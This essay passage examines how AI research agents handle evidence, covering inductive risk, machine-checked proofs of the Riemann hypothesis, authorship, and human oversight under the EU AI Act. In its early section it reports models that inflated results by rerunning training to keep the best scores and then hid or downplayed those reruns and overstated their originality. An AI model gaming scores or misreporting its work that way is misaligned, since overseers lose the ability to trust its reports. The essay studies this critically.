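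Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure dropped to 15% after adjusting for time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because training involves chance, this makes a useless method look useful. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of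 the model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were, although their own notes showed which existing work they had built on.

In the isopropyl ester example, an agent drew the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In this case, the models used their understanding of how their evidence worked to produce a better-looking number. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, the true result differed from the rewarded one, and the models reported the rewarded one.

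Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments, giving its own failed attempts more weight than a method that worked.

### Two papers that their original authors rejected

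Giving up too early was also the main problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

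The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. They agreed that the agents had started well, with ideas much like the reviewers' own early ones. The agents had also done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but they misjudged what their experiments had established.

Both agents dropped good ideas after small tests that were unlikely to detect a real effect. In the study on detecting unfamiliar data, the agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this inference "a huge leap".

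A little arithmetic shows how big the leap is. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right. A weak test would detect the effect 30% of the time if it were real, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time if it weren't. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right becomes

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

The researcher should be only slightly less confident than before. With a strong test that detects a real effect 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.10, and dropping the idea would be reasonable. The agents treated weak tests as strong ones and so gave the new evidence far too much weight, whereas agents in Zhang and Li's experiments often gave it too little.

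Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. Over about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts would make later. In its final review of the paper on unfamiliar data, it pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work, which was also Nguyen's objection. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though the one studying personas also ran stronger follow-up experiments that its reviewer had asked for. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When an outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the rest, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

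Kirgis and colleagues also describe the agents doing much better. When a new result seemed to overturn one agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Five times, a helper program invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. There was no sign of the score inflation that Epoch AI found. The agents dropped their more impressive initial claims when the experiments didn't support them.

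Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to hand in a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up failures. Several members of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the results. Some of the researchers attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, and others to agents getting locked into a conclusion. However, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold led to most of the same problems.

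### Having a capacity and using it

These results show that AI systems can interpret evidence. When gene names were hidden, an agent followed reversed data in 93% of runs. Sonnet 4.5 identified what the missing hydrogen atoms meant, and the referee in Kirgis and colleagues' study identified what six failed statistics didn't prove. But the agents don't use these abilities reliably when they remember an answer, have a target score or need to finish a paper.

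Simion's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it well fits this pattern, but it doesn't settle how to describe the agents. A familiar gene name might block an agent's capacity to respond to the data, or the agent might use an unblocked capacity badly. George's prejudice against women's testimony raised the same difficulty. The agents are easier to judge on accounts that require an actual response to reasons. An agent that keeps PECAM1 on the swapped file without thinking about it fails on that occasion, regardless of what it might have done with the names hidden.

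It also matters which part of the system has the capacity. The referee and the writer in Kirgis and colleagues' study were copies of one model, given different instructions and different texts. The system as a whole detected its mistake but didn't correct it, much like a research group in which a junior member keeps raising the decisive objection and the lead author only adds footnotes.

A single model's behaviour can vary this much between tasks. When Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to beat a particular score, it repeated runs to inflate its result. When Kirgis and colleagues asked it for a sound paper, it preregistered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. The scaffolds also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be wary of general claims that a model does or doesn't respect evidence.

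None of this shows that the agents are epistemic agents. A program of a few lines would score 100% on evidence-grounded accuracy if it calculated Zhang and Li's statistic and printed a warning when a gene was missing, but it would have no claim to agency. Zhang and Li describe responsiveness to evidence as necessary for reasoning from data but not sufficient for good science. The biologist with the swapped file also asks whether she should trust the file, which the short program can't do. To test for that, researchers would have to tell an agent something about the data's origin, such as that a trainee had merged the columns by hand, and see whether it became more willing to keep its answer and say why.

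## Deciding what counts as knowledge

Suppose the hospital's agent has interpreted its evidence well and puts the chance that the drug helps at 0.8. Whether the drug lowers the risk depends on the patients' kidneys, not on anyone's verdict. The team still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to accept that the drug helps. The hospital must then decide whether doctors who never saw the records should rely on the finding.

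The answers can differ. The drug may work even though the evidence for it is thin, or the team may accept the finding on good evidence and be wrong. The team may also accept it as a starting point for another study but not as a reason to prescribe the drug. Someone who wants people to keep control of what counts as knowledge could mean any of these judgements, and the case for human control isn't the same for each.

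### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence alone never settles whether to accept a hypothesis. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

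A little algebra turns Rudner's point into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the drug helps, *A* the cost of accepting that it helps when it doesn't, and *R* the cost of rejecting it when it does. If correct decisions cost nothing, then on average

accepting costs (1 − *p*) × *A*

rejecting costs *p* × *R*

Accepting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*. Rearranging gives

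accept when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose the team thinks that recommending a useless drug would be nine times as bad as missing a useful one. If it scores these harms as 9 and 1, the threshold for accepting a finding is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so it should reject a finding that has a 0.8 probability of being true. Accepting the finding would do an average harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while rejecting it would do 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the team should accept the same finding. Two hospitals could therefore agree about every figure in the report and reach opposite decisions without either misreading the data.

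A hospital can also ask for more evidence. A trial might settle the question at a loss of 0.5 on the same scale, counting both delay and money. The team with losses of 9 and 1 should run it, because its best alternative has an expected loss of 0.8. With equal losses of 1, accepting the finding immediately has an expected loss of only 0.2, so the trial isn't worth running.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let whoever acts on it judge how bad a mistake would be. A single verdict couldn't suit every use, since a batch of vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability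 is 0.8. Jeffrey answered that being 80% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) explains why the work doesn't divide as cleanly as Jeffrey's view suggests, with the AI agent reporting 0.8 and people doing the rest. Douglas discusses studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Over the years, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours will raise more false alarms and miss fewer real dangers. So before anyone calculates a probability, someone has already made choices that favour one kind of mistake over the other.

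The hospital's agent made such a choice when it picked the laboratory value that counts as a complication. In her later work, Douglas holds that values may help determine how much evidence to demand but must not replace evidence. The surgeons' hopes for a cheap drug therefore don't justify raising 0.8 to 0.95.

### Who sets the costs

Rudner's argument shows that the threshold depends on somebody's values, but not whose. Patients awaiting surgery may fear kidney damage far more than a few days of side effects, while the hospital's managers may worry most about having to withdraw a drug recommendation. Often nobody in the hospital chooses the threshold. Much medical research uses a significance level of 5%, which limits how often a study of a useless drug gives a false positive. That convention doesn't reflect how much a mistake would harm these patients, and an agent that applies it because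 textbooks do has adopted someone else's decision.

A system can apply costs that people have set. The formula takes one line of code, and the strongest language models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment could follow the same rule when the researchers stated the costs in words. Estimating *p* accurately is harder. Zhang and Li found that agents often keep a remembered answer when the data contradict it, and a high threshold doesn't help much if the probability bears little relation to the patients.

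The agent could make its report more useful by letting readers judge for themselves how bad each kind of error would be. At a probability of 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 that the drug helps, so anyone who thinks a false acceptance is less than four times as bad as a false rejection should accept the finding. The agent could report that break-even figure and how it changes under other definitions of the complication. This would recover much of Jeffrey's division of labour, though the agent would still decide which alternative definitions to try.

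There is a good reason to let people, rather than the agent, decide how much each kind of error matters. Patients have a claim to a say in how much risk they take, and they would keep that claim even if the agent could predict their choices more accurately than their doctors can. This reason would hold even if the agent were an epistemic agent in every sense.

### Proofs that a program can check

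In mathematics, software can now settle whether a proof is correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at the level of logic and the foundations of mathematics, which in practice takes a computer. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. It tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Inductive risk almost disappears, because the chance of error is so small that the verdict is the same whether the threshold for accepting a proof is 0.9 or 0.999.

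The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of ½. The function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

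The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

The condition about the statement most needs a mathematician. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive integer solutions to *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for *n* of 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement may then have a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended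 result.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this danger was small. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted the version in Mathlib. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found several bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of a proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

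*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude also wrote the proof. But nobody has to trust Claude's judgement, or Alpöge's, to accept that the hypothesis is true, because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same result.

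### What mathematicians still did

Other results from the same autumn had less well-tested statements. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalised results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only a later corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Readers who see "checked in Lean" therefore still have to find out which statement the code proves.

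Deciding what counts as knowledge can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a formal version with 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument had a problem, so their proof took a different route.

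However, understanding the statement of this theorem requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is evidence because if a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. But a proof wouldn't catch a definition that was too broad, since a longer list is easier to prove complete, so someone still has to read the definitions.

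People also want to understand why a theorem is true, but they can't yet do so for the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

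Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians believe it because many independent checkers have accepted a proof. On the traditional analysis, mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, since the checkers' agreement justifies their belief. Reliabilists should agree because this method almost never accepts a false theorem, and internalists can point to the evidence mathematicians have of its reliability. The knowledge is unusual because mathematicians understand so little of the proof. They can use the theorem in other proofs at once, but they can't yet apply the proof's methods to other problems.

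This is one reason a community may want more than truth before it relies on a result. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to care less about being first to prove something and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and finding the right proof rather than the first one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, if thousands of proofs in a shared library build on an awkward definition, replacing it later means repairing all of them, even though every one was correct.

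None of this proves that only people could have done the remaining work. An AI system could compare a formal definition with a textbook, and might well notice a stray zero sooner than a tired mathematician. Such systems may also get better at simplifying proofs. A system can also find a mismatch between a statement and what mathematicians meant, but what they meant is still the standard. Mathematicians also set the standard for importance, if an important theorem is one that helps them understand something they care about.

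The hospital has no program that can certify that the drug helps, as Lean can check a proof, so its doctors have to decide how much to trust the agent's claim that it does.

### Instruments, witnesses and authorities

Philosophers distinguish between beliefs based on reading instruments and beliefs based on *testimony*, meaning what other people tell us. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs people get from a chatbot belong to neither category.

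Accounts of instruments deal mainly with readings and indicators. A driver can learn from a fuel gauge that the tank is half full because the fuel level causes the needle's position. Keith Lehrer thinks the driver must also accept that the gauge is trustworthy and be able to defend this against objections. Sosa thinks her grounds for trusting it grow as it keeps giving correct readings. Freiman objects that these accounts assess the device, or the driver's eyesight, rather than a claim in ordinary language. They also focus on a single person and leave out the engineers and others she depends on.

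Accounts of testimony deal with claims in language, but they assume a human speaker with a moral character. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, *technology-based beliefs*, which come from a nonhuman source but contain claims that people can examine as they would a person's.

The category describes the situation well, but the hospital can't use it to decide when to believe its agent. A philosophy thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), raises this objection to new and revised concepts in general. It recommends modelling an AI system as a human witness without claiming it is one, much as scientists use analogies they know to be imperfect. The hospital could ask what it would want to know about a visiting consultant whose reasoning it couldn't follow, such as her record on similar questions and who pays her.

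This suggestion is practical, as long as people also look for places where the analogy fails. A consultant who never received the patients' records would normally decline to give a verdict, but Zhang and Li's agents often gave one anyway.

An *epistemic authority* is someone whose word gives others a strong reason to believe something because she is much better placed to know. On a common view, she deliberately passes her beliefs on to laypeople, which would exclude anything without beliefs or intentions. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), replies that laypeople also depend on authorities in other ways. For instance, a ship's captain can follow a harbour pilot's course without learning what the pilot believes about the rocks.

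Moti Mizrahi's work suggests that an expert's authority may be only a weak reason to believe a claim. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion Are Weak Arguments* (2013), he cited research in which experts' opinions were only slightly more accurate than chance and much less accurate than formal decision procedures. His conclusion is too general, because experts in some fields, such as weather forecasting, do far better than this, but it is useful for deciding when to trust AI. The hospital should ask how often the agent has been right about similar questions, since its accuracy may differ greatly between reading a table and judging whether a drug works.

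In *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but never a credible ordinary testifier. This seems backwards because experts usually inform us by testifying. One way to make sense of it is to separate accuracy from the relationship between speaker and hearer. If a colleague tells the statistician that the records are complete and somebody later challenges this, she can send the challenger to her colleague, who then owes an explanation. If the agent told her, she can ask it again, but she has to defend having relied on it herself.

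### Who signs the paper

Authorship rules make the same distinction. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that AI agents don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. They ask scientists who use them to oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. COPE's rule against AI authors has a similar basis but also covers legal responsibility.

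Mathematicians hold much the same position. Since June 2026, thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. But AI companies assign authorship in different ways, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. OpenAI has published hundreds of papers with the company as sole author, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Axiom's formalisation credits 31 people.

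David Holmes, one of the declaration's authors, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally bundled several roles together. The Riemann proof pulls them apart.

| Role of an author | Who filled it for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Had the ideas | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude far ahead near the end by Alpöge's account |
| Wrote the text | AI wrote the formal proof, and Alpöge announced it |
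| Takes responsibility for mistakes | Alpöge |
| Can answer further questions | Nobody fully, so far |
| Deserves a reputation for it | Unclear, though the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise |

Credit and responsibility needn't go together. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that no human had received credit for the solution and that none should. Someone could agree with him and still want a person to be responsible for the paper.

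Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, goes further and defines an author as the person who can answer for a text, whether or not everything in it started with her. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* puts most weight on formulating original questions and developing concepts, though it also includes taking responsibility. Bjerre's definition gives a firmer reason for excluding AI systems. A test of originality would exclude many doctoral students who work on inherited problems, and a system like AutoDiscovery, which proposes its own hypotheses, might partly pass it.

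### Whether answerability belongs to the system

If AI systems can't answer for their work, the reason could lie in the systems or in our institutions. We can test which it is by imagining that one changes while the other stays the same.

Suppose first that the institutions change but the agent does not. A new law requires every research agent to have a licence and an insurance fund. If an agent's error harms patients, the fund compensates them and a regulator withdraws the licence. The agent now has a legal standing that it lacked before. Companies already have such a standing. They can own property, pay damages and lose a licence, and OpenAI can sign a paper partly because people can sue it. So the claim that an AI system *cannot* have legal responsibility describes current law, which a parliament could change.

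But legal standing isn't enough. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child. The sow suffered the consequences, but she couldn't have understood the charge or explained herself under any court procedure. A company is different because it has employees who can give its reasons and change what it does.

Suppose the law stays as it is and the system changes. To answer for a finding, an agent would have to give the reasons it actually relied on and withdraw the finding if those reasons turned out to be bad. The contrast between Kirgis and colleagues' results and Epoch AI's suggests that current agents do this unevenly. Researchers can measure how well agents do this, and developers may improve it.

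It also has to be clear who is answering. If a doctor questions the hospital's report six months later, the original run will be over and the model may have been replaced. A newer model or any competent statistician could explain the stored record, but neither would be answering for their own judgement. A system with lasting memory and a stable identity would avoid this problem, and developers could build one.

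Consequences are the hardest part of making an AI system answerable for its errors. A doctor has a reason to be careful because she could lose her licence, and her apology means something because she minds having harmed someone. Developers can retrain a model that made a mistake, which may well prevent the next one, but that alone doesn't mean the model has answered for its error, any more than recalibrating a thermometer means the thermometer has. A sanction could give an AI system its own reason to be careful only if the system has aims and interests. Whether it does is disputed, and an institution can't settle the question by decree.

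Answerability therefore depends partly on the system and partly on institutions. Timaite and Castelle are right that other people have to grant the status. Resnik and colleagues' point about *moral* responsibility depends more on what the system is like, so it would still hold if the law changed, but might not hold for a sufficiently different system.

People can also struggle to meet this test. An institution can make someone formally responsible for a claim she can't actually answer for. Alpöge can explain what his theorem says and how others checked it, but he can't yet give a readable account of why it is true. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission and disclose how much of the paper they understand.

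A hospital could ask for the same disclosure. Before a doctor signs the agent's report, she should be able to explain what counted as a complication, where the 0.8 came from, and whose losses were used to set the threshold. If she can't and the drug turns out to be useless, the hospital can blame her, but nobody will be able to tell the patients why their doctors recommended it.

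## What a human overseer must be able to do

A doctor's signature on the hospital agent's report is worth something only if she might have refused to sign. If she would have signed any report that looked competent, her approval doesn't depend on the evidence, and she fails the one condition nearly every account of epistemic agency shares. People who argue for keeping a human in the loop usually assume that the human exercises the agency the machine lacks, but researchers can check whether she does.

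To check an overseer's judgment, researchers can change the AI's advice about a patient's scan without changing the scan itself, and see whether the overseer's verdict changes too. This resembles Zhang and Li's test of machines.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

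*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if her stop button doesn't work or if her workplace ignores her objections by default. The hospital's doctor would lack it if the prescribing software used the finding before she had read the report. An option still counts if the overseer would hate to use it, such as a button that halts a whole production line.

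An overseer has *epistemic access* when she knows enough to recognise a risk and to tell which action would avert it. She doesn't need to know everything about the system. Her access fails if a warning leaves her only a few seconds to work out what is wrong, or if the agent's report leaves out which laboratory value counted as a complication.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have a working stop button and excellent displays but lack self-control because the job is so dull that her mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues take this condition from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which McHugh adapted for beliefs. Self-control in this sense therefore requires the ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

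*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might meet the other three conditions perfectly and could still override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary conflicts of interest also weaken oversight. A manager who has to hire the strongest candidates may not look hard for unfairness in the system that ranks them. Someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because he doesn't know how to justify changing it.

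Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By their definition, a doctor who doesn't bother to read a report isn't responsible for missing an error in it, because she lacks the knowledge that epistemic access requires. But she is responsible, because her ignorance is her own fault, much as George's prejudice was his. They could reply that she had access because she could have read the report. Access would then be only an opportunity to know things, and someone could have it without ever noticing a risk.

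The link with responsibility fits how overseers see themselves. In a drone oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

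### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

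| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
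| Intervene or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control |

The list barely covers fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give companies a reason to care about those intentions. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. For example, a doctor could interpret "6 in 100" correctly without knowing that the hospital tests one group of patients more often than the other.

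These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. These rules may not apply to a research agent at all if the Act doesn't class it as high-risk.

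Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The requirement about it is the weakest of the five because it only requires overseers to be aware of the bias, and someone can be aware of a bias without resisting it, like Mason's overconfident weather forecaster.

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who should have been aware of this bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. The trial had no untrained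 doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from being misled.

### Whether the pair beats the machine

It seems obvious that a person and an AI system together should do at least as well as either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

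*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

Human-AI pairs did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The second figure slightly exaggerates the loss, because whichever of the two scored higher in a given experiment may have done so partly by chance.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks.

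| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is also how most human oversight works. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Tasks that involved creating something went better than those that involved choosing between options, where *g* was −0.27.

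Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and still found a loss. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), a comparison that only 171 of the results allowed.

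Improvements over people working alone were larger this time when explanations were provided and when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. When they divided the work, results also came closer to beating both people alone and AI alone. These are correlations across very different experiments, and humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

A little algebra shows why a good machine is hard to improve on. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils by overriding them. The pair's accuracy is

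*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and this is higher than *a* only when

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To improve on the accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time, an overseer has to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than nineteen times as likely.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was 75% accurate. They overrode 39% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones. Because right answers were three times as common, their overrides introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. Their decisions were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. Richer displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

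These calculations treat every mistake as equally bad, but oversight often exists to prevent a few very bad ones. If letting an error through is ten times as bad as a needless override, the required ratio drops by a factor of ten, to 0.3 for the 75% system and 1.9 for the 95% one. The same participants would then be worth having with the weaker system but not with the stronger one. The performance studies are therefore compatible with useful human oversight, but they show that someone who wants it has to specify which errors the overseer is there to catch and check that she catches them.

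### When the advice is wrong

Some experiments plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared clinicians' diagnoses when a support system was right and when it was wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measured how misleading advice affected professionals in a dermatology task and non-experts in an art task.

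| Who | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% with right advice | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% with right advice | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% with right advice | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% with right advice | 40.0% |
| Professionals in dermatology | 51.0% without the advice | 43.9% |
| Non-experts in the art task | 51.2% without the advice | 34.0% |

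Comparisons with correct advice exaggerate the harm of wrong advice, because correct advice also helps people. The radiologists' results are still alarming, because their ratings depended heavily on the suggestion even though they could see the mammogram the whole time.

The radiologists were responding to reasons, since advice is evidence too. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, the formula for coin tosses that Li and colleagues used gives the next one a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.92, of being correct. Even the very experienced radiologists were right only 82% of the time with good advice, so deferring to a system that seemed better was reasonable. But an overseer's job is to catch the cases where the system is wrong, and a habit of deferring makes her miss them, even if it is reasonable on average. On Simion's account, the radiologists exercised their epistemic agency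 badly. On Sosa's, they should have asked whether they were still in a position to judge the image after seeing the suggestion.

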